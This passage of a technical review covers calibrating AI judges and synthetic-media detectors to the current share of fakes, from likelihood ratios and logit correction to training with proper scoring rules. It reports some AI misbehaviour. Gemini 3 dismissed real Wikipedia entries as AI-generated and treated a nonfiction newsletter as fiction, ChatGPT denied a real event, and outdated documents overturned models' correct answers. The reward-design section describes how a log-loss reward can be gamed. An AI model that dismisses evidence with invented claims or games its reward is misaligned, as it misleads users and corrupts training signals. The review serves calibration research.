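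The overshoot would do more harm in a judge with good evidence. If an item has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of being fake and the stated share of fakes is 20%, the correct posterior is 96%. A judge that gave the log prior odds four times their proper weight would get 28% and call the item real.

### Why the benchmark is a reference and not a norm

Laubrock uses 2.77 as a reference point because it describes an ideal observer in a stable environment, where the stated share is the right prior. In a changing environment, it can be sensible to give the stated share less weight. If a newsroom's figure is three months old and a new video generator has come out since, a careful judge would move only part of the way towards it. People also usually adjust by less than the benchmark.

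Doubt about the figure could justify the base models' small shifts, but it is hard to see how it could justify shifts two to four times the benchmark. Laubrock's tentative explanation is that a post-trained model treats the sentence more as a hint about the expected answer than as information to weigh against the text.

Another possible explanation for the overshoot is that post-trained models give more extreme log-odds about everything. If a model doubles all its log-odds, a correct shift of 2.77 becomes 5.54, even though the model weighs the prior correctly against the text. Halving all the log-odds would correct both the shift and the individual values. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones, so at least part of the overshoot probably comes from log-odds being more extreme in general.

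The differences shrink when measured against that spread. The stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. This relative shift grew with post-training in five families and fell in OLMo 3 Think. When the human share was named first, the shift hardly changed in OLMo 2 (2.5 before post-training and 2.4 after) but still rose from 0.8 to 4.2 in Gemma 3 4B. Stretching could therefore explain OLMo 2's apparent overreaction under that wording, but not Gemma's.

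The benchmark also treats the ratio of the two answer words' probabilities as a posterior. This is a rough approximation for base models, which put only about half of their probability on those words.

### No matching experiment on images or video

Nobody appears to have varied the stated share of fakes in the same way for images or video. Kim and colleagues did not state the share of fakes in their portrait test, and they kept the mix of examples fixed. The results on German text may not apply to leading chatbots, because the models tested were far smaller and most could barely do the task.

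The ideal-observer formula predicts that, in such an experiment, the best c should fall by 2.77 ÷ d′ when the stated share of fakes rises from 20% to 80%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on portraits, where d′ was 3.13, that is a drop of about 0.9. For GPT-5.5 on crisis footage, where d′ was 0.70, it is a drop of about 4, enough for a model to go from calling almost everything real to calling almost everything fake. A stated share should therefore matter most for the footage that models find hardest to judge.

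### Labelled examples

Labelled examples can show a model what fakes currently look like, which may improve discrimination, and the share of fakes among them may indicate how common fakes are. Laubrock tested only the first effect, using sets that were always half human and half AI. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped.

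The closest evidence on how the mix of examples affects a model's answers comes from medical images. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled photographs of skin lesions and asked whether new lesions were malignant. With the number of examples held constant, all three models answered "malignant" more often as the share of malignant examples rose, and the relationship was close to linear. GPT-4o and Gemini showed a similar pattern on chest X-rays, apart from outliers when every example was positive, but Claude declined to answer too often for a reliable result.

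The models also learned different rates for different groups. When malignant lesions were more common in examples with one skin tone, dark or light, the models predicted malignancy more often for new patients with that skin tone, by up to 30 percentage points. The effect was weaker for men and women on X-rays, where the models had more trouble identifying the group. If the same holds for synthetic media, a prompt with mostly fake storm clips and mostly real street scenes could give a model separate priors for dramatic and mundane footage. That is untested, and the three models date from 2024.

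A study of text found a lopsided effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The model saw only the text, along with four labelled examples. The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied the mix of "Yes" and "No" examples:

| Examples (Yes : No) | Accepted, NExT-QA benchmark | Accepted, MSVD-QA benchmark |
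|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58% | 64% |
| 2 : 2 (two sets) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| 3 : 1 | 86% | 83% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "Yes" examples raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points, but extra "No" examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leans towards "Yes", so "No" examples must cancel that lean before they can lower acceptance. If so, the examples an operator would use to correct a model's lean towards "real" might have little effect.

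That explanation is uncertain because, with balanced examples, the model accepted about as many answers as people did, which doesn't suggest a bias. There was also only one set of examples for each skewed mix, and the set with more "Yes" labels had a different blend of question types. Xu and colleagues found a nearly linear effect, which suggests that the asymmetry is not universal.

Models tend to favour the label that appears most often in the examples they are given. Researchers call this majority-label bias and usually try to remove it. But *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a correction that ignores the mix of labels in the examples can also discard real information about the prior. The bias is useful to an operator whose examples contain the same share of fakes as current traffic. The same paper describes a bias towards the labels that come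 last, so the operator also needs to shuffle the examples.

Examples are a poor way to convey a small share. Four examples can represent 25% or 50%, but representing 2% takes at least 50. The choice of examples also adds noise. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, using different examples while keeping the mix at two real and two fake changed about one answer in four, partly because of random variation.

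### Today's date and the training cutoff

To draw the right conclusion from today's date, a model would need an accurate estimate of when its training data end, and models often get this wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the event date at which the answers got worse. For Grok 4 that date was late 2024, which matches the cutoff its developer declared, but the model gave November 2023 when asked directly. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B it was September 2023, while the model gave September 2021 and the company had declared July 2024. A model that places its cutoff too early would overestimate how much time has passed and might raise its prior too far.

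Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers became worse for material from early 2023 and then collapsed for material from December 2024, possibly because its developer trained it in stages. Its prior about synthetic media could blend several periods.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its knowledge is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations detected whether a fact had changed since training with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on the models' uncertainty scored 0.49 to 0.57, close to guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about which facts are out of date, but it doesn't reliably affect the models' answers. It is unknown whether models contain similar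 information about a quantity like the share of fakes.

Models may fail to use the relevant dates even when the prompt includes them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 50 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. They showed models the same old document twice, once with a date when it still applied and once with a later date. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also specified when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The equivalent for synthetic media would be to give the model the new share and the date from which it applies, so that it need not infer either from the current date.

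There appears to be no controlled test of whether the date alone changes models' judgments about real and fake images. Two anecdotes are discouraging because Gemini 3 explained away the date instead of updating on it. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that, in a dispute with Karpathy about the year, the model argued that genuine Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed their supposed "dead giveaways". A forum post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that while the model was editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario".

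### Search results

Gemini 3 had no internet access when it argued with Karpathy about the date, and it accepted the date once it could search, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. But a search tool helps only when the model uses it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test by Wired in January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's model did not, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

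Looking up the share of fakes would update a model's prior for every item, whereas looking up a news event gives it evidence about only one. But the figures it finds may be out of date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models an outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without it. When the models were not told to trust the document, it overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When they were told to follow it, it overturned 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test on GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

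A search for the share of synthetic media could easily return Europol's 2022 forecast of 90% or a 2025 count of one app's recommendations. Ranking newer documents higher reduced such errors by 5 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were reliable, but a recent figure can still describe the wrong population. An operator that has measured the share in its own traffic would do better to put that number in the prompt.

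### A protocol for testing stated shares

Before relying on a stated share, an operator can test how a particular model responds to one:

1. Take matched synthetic and authentic items from after the model's training cutoff, and judge every item in a fresh conversation.
2. Run the full set without a stated share, then with stated shares of 2%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The run without one is needed because merely adding Laubrock's sentence, with a share of 50%, moved c by 0.42 on average.
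3. Record the log-odds of "AI" against "real" for each item. If the model's interface gives only verdicts, use −c × d′, the log of the implied prior odds.
4. Plot the average log-odds against the log prior odds of the stated shares, which are −3.89, −2.20, −0.85, 0 and 1.39. An ideal observer gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A flatter line means that the model underuses the share, and a steeper one that it overreacts.
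5. Check whether the model stretches all its log-odds. Platt scaling on the labelled items gives the factor *a* that corrects for this. A slope of 2 with an *a* of 0.5 means that the model weighs the share correctly but exaggerates everything. If d′ is near zero, *a* is too, and this check cannot tell the two apart.
6. Repeat with other wordings: the authentic share first, "one in five" for 20%, and the answer options in reverse order. Add a control sentence with the same percentages about something irrelevant, such as how many of the pictures are in landscape format. If that also moves the answers, the model is reacting to the numbers and not to what they mean.

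Because the slope varies with wording, the operator can trust any one slope only so far. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, swapping the order of two percentages lowered the slope from 3.8 to 2.0, so a correction tuned to one phrasing would have been badly wrong for the other.

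## Correcting a trained detector for a new share of fakes

A trained detector has no prompt in which an operator could state the current share of fakes, but the operator can correct its scores. If only the share has changed, the correction is a single addition:

new logit = old logit + ln(new prior odds) − ln(old prior odds)

For the ship clip, moving the prior from 2% to 30% adds 3.04 to the log-odds and raises the probability from 10% to 70%. *Shift Happens* makes the same correction directly on probabilities, multiplying each class's probability by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to one. For the clip, this gives 10% × 30/2 = 1.5 for fake and 90% × 70/98 = 0.64 for real, and 1.5 is 70% of their sum.

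The size and sign of the constant depend on the old prior. A detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake images gives the same clip an 84% chance of being fake. Its old prior is 50%, so moving to 30% subtracts 0.85 and again gives 70%. An operator who wrongly believed the detector's old prior was 2% would add 3.04 and get 99%.

### What the constant assumes

The operator has to know the old prior, but the vendor of a commercial detector may not disclose the share of fakes in its training data. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) estimate the old prior without labels by averaging the model's predictions on a set of items from before the change. If the model was calibrated on those items, its average prediction equals their true class shares.

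They tested this on text with a hosted classifier called Jev, resampling the data to simulate changes in class shares. Expectation-maximisation with the substitute prior lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled data lowered the error far more. The substitute prior is also least accurate for badly calibrated models. On financial sentiment, matching the true class shares would have required moving 17% to 38% of the models' average prediction to other classes.

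The scores also have to be calibrated. Suppose a detector doubles every log-odds, so that it gives the ship clip 1.2% instead of 10%. Adding 3.04 to the log-odds then raises the score to only 21%, instead of the correct 70%. This is why Alexandari and colleagues calibrate first. Operators can't correct a score of exactly zero this way, because its log-odds stay at minus infinity whatever they add.

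Finally, real and fake items must each look as they did before. The derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* requires only that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. A new generator would not undermine the correction if the detector scored its output as it scored older fakes, but the detector usually scores it lower.

### Why detectors call unfamiliar fakes real

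Training on equal numbers of real and fake images should not bias a detector towards "real", yet on new generators such detectors miss many fakes while still recognising most real images. Yang and colleagues explain that training rewards a shortcut. The detector learns to spot superficial flaws in the fakes it sees, such as frequency noise or inconsistent edges, and labels everything else real, including fakes without those flaws.

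They split the correction that such a detector needs into two terms:

correct log-odds = detector's logit + ln[P_new(x | fake) ÷ P_old(x | fake)] + ln(new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

P(x | fake) is how common an image like x is among fakes. The last term is the prior correction from above, and the middle term is the class-conditional correction. The middle term is positive when x is more typical of today's fakes than of the training fakes, which means the detector underestimates the probability that x is fake. A similar term for real images drops out because Yang and colleagues assume that real images have not changed.

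The middle term normally differs from image to image. Yang and colleagues treat it as a constant because each generator's output deviates consistently from older fakes. A single number can then correct for both terms.

Taken literally, that assumption is very restrictive. New fakes must fill a narrower part of the old range to outnumber old ones by the same factor wherever they occur, because probabilities add up to one. For example, if all new fakes looked like the most convincing tenth of the training fakes, the factor would be 10 and the constant would be ln 10, or about 2.3. The assumption fails if a new generator produces fakes in a style absent from the training fakes.

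Adding a constant to the logits can still put the threshold in the right place when the assumption fails, but the probabilities will be off. Suppose the scores of real images and old fakes follow bell curves of equal width with a d′ of 4, and a new generator's fakes score lower, so that d′ falls to 2. With equal numbers of real images and new fakes, an item halfway between the two should get a logit of 0, but the detector gives it −4. Adding 4 to every logit fixes the threshold but leaves every logit twice as extreme as it should be, so an item that should get 88% gets 98%. Platt scaling would instead halve the original logits and add 2, which would make every probability right.

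### Fitting one number, with and without labels

Yang and colleagues leave the detector as it is and fit only the constant. With labels, they take a small sample of images from the new source, by default 100, and smooth the logits of the real and the fake ones into two curves. They then choose the threshold that minimises

false-positive rate + share of fakes missed

This takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and it worked well with as few as ten images.

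Without labels, the method sets the threshold at the point around which all the logits balance, which the paper's appendix gives as the average logit. This threshold is sensible if half the sample is fake and the real and fake logits have similar spreads. In that case, if real images average −4 and fakes +2, the threshold is −1, midway between them.

However, the average moves in the wrong direction when the share of fakes changes. The threshold should rise when fakes are rarer, but in this example the average falls to −2.2 when 30% of the sample is fake and to −3.9 when 2% is. A threshold of −3.9 is very close to the score of a typical authentic image, so the detector would flag nearly half of all authentic images. This version is unsuitable for an operator whose traffic is mostly authentic.

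### Results on balanced benchmarks

Yang and colleagues applied both versions to nine detectors on two benchmarks, AIGCDetectBenchmark with 16 generators and GenImage with eight. With labels, the detectors' average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points on the first and by 4.9 to 16.2 on the second. Without labels, it rose by 0.9 to 7.8 and by 1.5 to 15.8. They also tried Chameleon, a collection of AI images that people had mistaken for photographs. The averages hide large differences:

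| Detector and test images | Original accuracy | Constant fitted with labels | Constant fitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, images from GLIDE | 53% | 97% | 96% |
| Fusing, GenImage average | 76% | 90% | 81% |
| AIDE, AIGCDetectBenchmark average | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| CNNSpot, images from VQDM | 50% | 51% | 40% |
| LNP, Chameleon | 57% | 59% | 52% |

RINE ranked almost all of GLIDE's images above the real ones, and it performed badly on them only because its threshold was wrong. CNNSpot could not separate VQDM's images from real ones at any threshold. The constant also recovered some of the accuracy lost to compression. Saving the first benchmark's images as JPEGs at quality 90 cut AIDE's accuracy from 93% to 60%, and the labelled version of the constant raised it to about 76%.

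These results do not test a correction for prevalence. The training data and the two main benchmarks are half fake, so the prior term is zero and the gains come entirely from the change in what fakes look like. Yang and colleagues also appear to have fitted a separate constant for each generator. Real traffic mixes generators, and an operator who doesn't know where an image came from has to use one constant for every image. A constant large enough to catch the newest generator's fakes may flag many authentic images.

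### The threshold still assumes that half of all items are fake

The labelled version gives equal weight to the false-positive rate and the share of fakes missed. That is the right sum to minimise when half of all items are fake and both mistakes are equally bad. At a prevalence of π, the share of items judged wrongly is

(1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × share of fakes missed

Suppose a detector's scores for fake and authentic items follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart (a d′ of 2). The equal-weight threshold catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of authentic items. If 200 of 10,000 items are fake, it catches 168 of them and wrongly flags about 1,560 authentic items, so nine in ten flags are wrong. The threshold that minimizes total mistakes at this 2% prevalence would catch only 34 fakes, but it would make about 180 mistakes, compared with nearly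 1,600 for the equal-weight threshold.

Many studies choose thresholds this way. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tries 99 thresholds for each detector and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy, but notes that the right choice in practice may depend on how serious each type of error is.

The fit also removes the detector's lean, whatever caused it, so the operator doesn't need to know the old prior. The corrected detector behaves as if its prior were 50%, and the operator can adjust it to the current prevalence π by adding ln[π ÷ (1 − π)] to its logits, which is −3.89 at 2% and −0.85 at 30%. This works only if the logits have the right scale. If they are twice as extreme as they should be, adding −3.89 moves the threshold only half as far as it should. Platt scaling is therefore safer when there are enough labels to fit both a scale and an offset.

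### Fakes that score like real images

No constant can help if a generator's output gets the same scores as authentic images, because any threshold that catches more fakes also flags more real images.

Chameleon comes close to this case. Choosing the constant with labels raised the nine detectors' accuracy from a range of 57–63% to 59–67%. Even the starting figures overstate how well the detectors work, because calling everything real would give about 57% accuracy on this collection. Choosing the constant without labels made three of the detectors worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to heavily overlapping scores.

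Overlap seems to be common with recent generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 off-the-shelf detectors on images from 26 generators, 12 of them from 2026. On a test set that was half fake, most detectors were right about half the time. AIDE, which had scored 93% on the older benchmark, caught 0.1% of the fakes. A bad threshold alone could produce that figure, so Ding and colleagues also measured average precision, which summarises how well the scores rank fakes above real images and is about 50% for random scores. No detector exceeded 59.2%.

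The same is true of crisis footage. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the average AUROC of seven trained detectors ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the video generator. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, the detectors caught an average of only 3% to 8% of generated ones.

Other failures come mostly from the threshold. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that the detector DMID caught only 35% of the images from one version of the generator FLUX.1 at the default threshold of 50%, although its AUROC on them was about 0.92. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and a better threshold would catch 84% of these fakes at a false-positive rate of 16%. Distinguishing DMID's problem from AIDE's requires a measure of ranking such as AUROC, not just the share of fakes caught.

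### Correcting for image quality

Yang and colleagues assume that real images stay the same, but this often fails online, where platforms compress and resize uploads, and users crop and repost them. Gushchin and colleagues put real and generated images through 35 kinds of processing, from JPEG compression to added noise. Conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and wrongly flagged more real images. A general-purpose vision-language model answered "fake" more often under every group of distortions, so it caught more fakes but also flagged more real images. A single constant cannot correct these errors, because the right correction depends on what has happened to each copy.

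Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, make the correction depend on image quality. Their method, QuAD, also uses the fact that a viral image exists online in many copies:

1. Search the web for near-duplicates of the image.
2. Run the detector on each copy, and estimate each copy's quality with a separate model that needs no original for comparison.
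3. Look up how the detector's logits are distributed at that quality, for real images and for fakes. QuAD describes each distribution with a bell curve whose mean and width depend on quality, and it learns the curves from labelled images.
4. Replace the copy's logit with the log of how much more probable that logit is under the fake curve than under the real one.
5. Add up the corrected logits of all copies, and call the image fake if the sum is above zero.

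Suppose that for sharp copies the real curve is centred on −4 and the fake curve on +4, each with a standard deviation of 2. A logit of 2 then becomes 4, which is strong evidence of a fake. For badly compressed copies, the centres might be −2 and −1. The same logit of 2 then becomes 0.9, which is still evidence of a fake, but weaker. A logit of −1, which the detector would normally classify as real, becomes very weak evidence of a fake.

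Guillaro and colleagues tested QuAD with six detectors on two collections. For AncesTree they made 124 progressively degraded copies each of 100 real and 1,000 synthetic images. ReWIND contains 9,646 copies, found online, of 162 viral images. The figures are average balanced accuracies:

| Method | AncesTree | ReWIND |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Average over all copies | 73.2% | 63.0% |
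| Earliest copy found | | 67.3% |
| QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

On ReWIND, averaging all copies was no better than picking one at random, presumably because the many degraded copies outweighed the good ones. QuAD had learned its curves from AncesTree, and learning them from other ReWIND images instead raised its result only slightly, to 71.4%. QuAD did not help every detector, since CO-SPY did worse with it on ReWIND (62.3%) than with a plain average (65.7%).

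QuAD assumes equal priors, so an operator has to add the prior correction only once, after summing the copies' logits. Adding 3.04 to each of 20 copies would raise the total by 61 and make almost any image look fake. The method also treats the copies as independent evidence, although they all show the same picture and share its peculiarities. Twenty copies with a corrected logit of 0.5 each add up to 10, or a 99.995% probability that the image is fake, which is far too confident. The operator can use the sum to reach a verdict but should recalibrate it before reading it as a probability.

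Nobody appears to have tested such a correction on video, and Guillaro and colleagues leave it to future work. Video may need it even more, because simulated sharing almost eliminated detection of crisis clips in tests by Liang and colleagues.

### When to shift, recalibrate or retrain

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* asks whether to reweight a classifier's predictions for new priors or to train it again on data with the new class shares. If only the prevalence has changed and the scores are calibrated, reweighting is enough. The decision is harder when the fakes have changed too. It then depends on whether the detector still ranks fakes above authentic items:

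| What recent labelled items show | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores within each class are distributed as before | Add the prior constant |
| Fakes still rank well above authentic items, but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate on new labels, then set the prior |
| Fakes and authentic items get similar scores | Retrain on new fakes, recalibrate, then set the prior |

An operator can measure AUROC to within about 0.1 using a hundred recent items, half of them fake. That is precise enough to distinguish DMID's 0.92 from a result near 0.5. If fakes are too rare in the traffic to supply 50, the operator can make some with current generators and compress them as its platform would. Checking each major generator separately is more important than checking each kind of content, because Gushchin and colleagues found that average AUROC varied by 0.31 between generators but by only 0.05 between kinds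 of content.

If even the best available threshold would not be accurate enough for the job at today's prevalence, no correction to the detector's scores will help. There is no fixed AUROC below which recalibration stops being worthwhile.

Retraining can recover a lot of accuracy with little data. Ding and colleagues retrained detectors on 12,660 of their images, half of them real, and AIDE's accuracy rose from 50% to 87%. But another detector, SAFE, reached only 58%, so retraining does not work well for every detector. In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a detector to each of 64 generators with a handful of examples. With one example it caught 76% of the fakes on average, and with ten 88%, while wrongly flagging about 3% of other images. When they adapted it to five generators in turn, its accuracy on the original kind of data fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%. Their method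 reuses old training images to prevent forgetting, so an operator would need to keep some of them.

A retrained detector still needs recalibration. When Ding and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on images from Wang and colleagues' collection, PPM-CLIP had the best average precision (85%) but wrongly flagged 58% of the real images. Its ranking carried over much better than its threshold. The retraining data were also half fake, so its prior did not reflect the current share of fakes either.

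The prior should therefore be applied last, as a separate constant. The operator can then update it whenever the estimated share of fakes changes, without modifying the detector or collecting new labels.

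## Training models whose prior can be updated

To correct a finished detector, someone has to work out how much of its score comes from evidence and how much from the prior. A developer who controls the training can keep the two separate from the start. The developer aims to train a model that outputs only the log likelihood ratio, and the operator then adds the current log prior odds. For the ship clip, the model would always output ln(49/9), or 1.69, and nobody would have to retrain it when the share of fakes changes.

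### Why log loss and the Brier score reward honest probabilities

The likelihood ratio is only as good as the probabilities it comes from, so the training has to favour the model's best estimate over an exaggerated one. Suppose that 70% of clips with a certain look are fake, and the model gives each of them a probability q of being fake. Log loss is −ln q for a fake clip and −ln(1 − q) for an authentic one. The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a fake clip and q² for an authentic one. Lower is better for both. The last column shows how often the model would be right if it answered "fake" with probability q:

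| Stated probability q | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 58% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 70% |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest on average when the model predicts the true 70%. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the average Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

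Counting right answers has the opposite effect, because the count keeps rising as q approaches 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that a model will become overconfident if its training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A prior can still go stale under a proper scoring rule, because the rule favours the probability that is correct for the training mix, not for today's traffic. The developer therefore also has to record the mix, build it into the loss or vary it.

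### Balanced training with a recorded class mix

The simplest method is ordinary training with log loss on a mix that the developer writes down. With y = 1 for a fake and y = 0 for an authentic item, the loss is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the evidence is what remains after subtracting the recorded prior:

log likelihood ratio = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln(training prior odds)

If the training data has equal numbers of real and fake items, the last term is zero and the detector's logit is the log likelihood ratio. Developers already train many detectors on balanced data, so they mostly need to publish the proportions of real and fake items and check the calibration.

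How the developer reaches that mix also matters. Alsulaimawi shows that randomly discarding items from the larger class preserves the likelihood ratio on average. SMOTE, a common technique that creates examples by interpolating between existing ones, distorts it. A developer who is short of fakes and makes thousands more with one generator would presumably have a similar problem, because the training fakes would no longer resemble the ones in circulation.

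Alsulaimawi trained five networks on different class mixes, from equal numbers of each class to the original imbalance, using squared error, which is the Brier score on a different scale. The method converts each network's output into a likelihood ratio, takes a weighted average of the logs of these ratios and then applies the current prior. The tests used tables of medical, biological and financial data, not media. When the rare class became four times rarer than in training, the method had an F1 score of 0.68 on mammography data, compared with 0.59 for logit correction after training and 0.28 for an uncorrected network. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are right.

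The averaging may explain much of that advantage. In a test on yeast data where the rare class became four times more common, five networks scored 0.63 and a single network scored 0.57, about the same as black-box shift estimation (0.56). The method also needs good calibration. Once the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies reached about 20 percentage points, it did worse than black-box shift estimation.

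A trained network's effective prior can differ slightly from the recorded mix of its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead corrects for the prior implied by a classifier's average predictions. This correction raised the accuracy of twelve existing classifiers of ordinary photographs by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

### Logit adjustment

A developer can also leave the data unbalanced and put the mix into the loss. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe this for any number of classes. With two classes, the network outputs a score s, and training adds the prior before calculating the loss:

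p = σ(s + ln(training prior odds))

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. The formula already supplies the prior, so the network has to learn only the log likelihood ratio. Suppose 2% of the training clips are fake, and 10% of those resembling the ship clip are. The log prior odds are −3.89, and the loss is lowest when s − 3.89 equals −2.20, the log-odds of 10%, which gives s = 1.69. After training, the developer removes the −3.89 and the operator adds the current log prior odds.

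Menon and colleagues instead wanted classifiers to recognise rare categories as reliably as common ones, so they used s on its own, which amounts to giving every category the same prior. Replacing that equal prior with a current one is a small change. According to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), a method called LADE adjusts the scores to the mix of categories in the test data. For medical images, *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) similarly builds a known prevalence into training and then predicts for populations with other prevalences, such as patients referred to a specialist.

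A more obvious way to handle rare fakes is to give each one more weight in the loss. Menon and colleagues explain that this has little effect on a network that fits its training data perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight. It is less clear whether logit adjustment during training works better than subtracting the prior afterwards. The two methods should give the same result for simple models whose loss has a single minimum, but they may give different results for neural networks.

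The developer must correct for the mix of real and fake items only once. If the developer balances the training data but leaves the loss set for 2% fakes, every score ends up 3.89 too high, which overstates the odds that an item is fake 49-fold. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports results for a similar double correction on small photographs in 100 categories. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0% overall, and from 62.4% to 48.7% on the most common categories.

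Logit adjustment, like a correction after training, assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out.

### Prevalence as an input

A third approach is to train one network across many simulated prevalences and tell it which one applies:

1. Draw a prevalence π at random, for example between 0.1% and 90%.
2. Draw a batch of items in which a share π is fake.
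3. Give the network each item x together with ln[π ÷ (1 − π)].
4. Adjust the network to lower the log loss, and repeat with a new π.

The loss is the average, over all the simulated prevalences, of

−[y ln p(x, π) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p(x, π))]

A network that minimises the training loss gives the correct posterior at every simulated prevalence. But if the prior is a single number, the network only learns an addition that the developer could have written in one line of code. The approach makes more sense when the prior has more structure, such as separate shares for dramatic and mundane footage or for each generator. The input could also be a set of recently audited clips, from which the network would estimate the shares.

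In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) train a network whose prior can be updated, using simulated statistical problems. They address a weakness that resembles a stale prior. Training a network on many datasets drawn from one prior fixes that prior in its weights, and changing it requires retraining. Their network instead takes as input 20 example datasets that share a prior, followed by the data it has to make predictions about. Replacing the examples changes the prior without changing the weights.

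On simulated regression problems, the network's predictions almost matched those of a much slower standard Bayesian method given the same examples. The network did better than the Bayesian method when the prior lay outside the training range and there were few observations. Zhu and colleagues also applied the network to real temperature data.

Other recent work supplies the prior more directly. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026), the network receives a description of the prior and the likelihood along with the data. *PriorGuide* (2025) describes an earlier system whose users enter a prior as a histogram, and proposes a way to adapt to a new prior without first training on many priors.

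Nobody appears to have trained an image or video detector this way. For a detector that needs only one overall share, balanced training with a recorded mix seems better because it is simpler and should give the same answers.

### Rewards for models that reason before they answer

General-purpose models often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers commonly train that behaviour with reinforcement learning. The reward can include a scoring rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right, and receives

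reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, and it then grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the more probable answer. For a clip that is 70% likely to be fake, answering "fake" with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average. Claiming 100% earns 0.40, and answering "real" with an accurate 30% earns 0.09.

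*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this reward uses the Brier score. Log loss has no upper limit, so an unsure model could earn a higher reward by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating almost no confidence in it. That loophole should matter less for judging media. If the only permitted answers are "real" and "AI", a model that is unsure about a clip has no certainly wrong answer to give.

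*SanSi* (2026) compares a reward of this kind with an ordinary supervised loss, for a model that assigns probabilities to a given set of options. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that answer. On average, it pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. Over three training runs, the average calibration error was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with the supervised loss, and accuracy was about the same (71.7% and 72.0%). The reward gave the lower calibration error in every run, but the gain was modest and the tasks did not involve media.

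When the correct label is known, *Narrow Decision Models* applies the scoring rule directly, because this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise of sampling answers. Images with known origins have such labels, so reinforcement learning would be worthwhile for them mainly when the model has to reason before answering.

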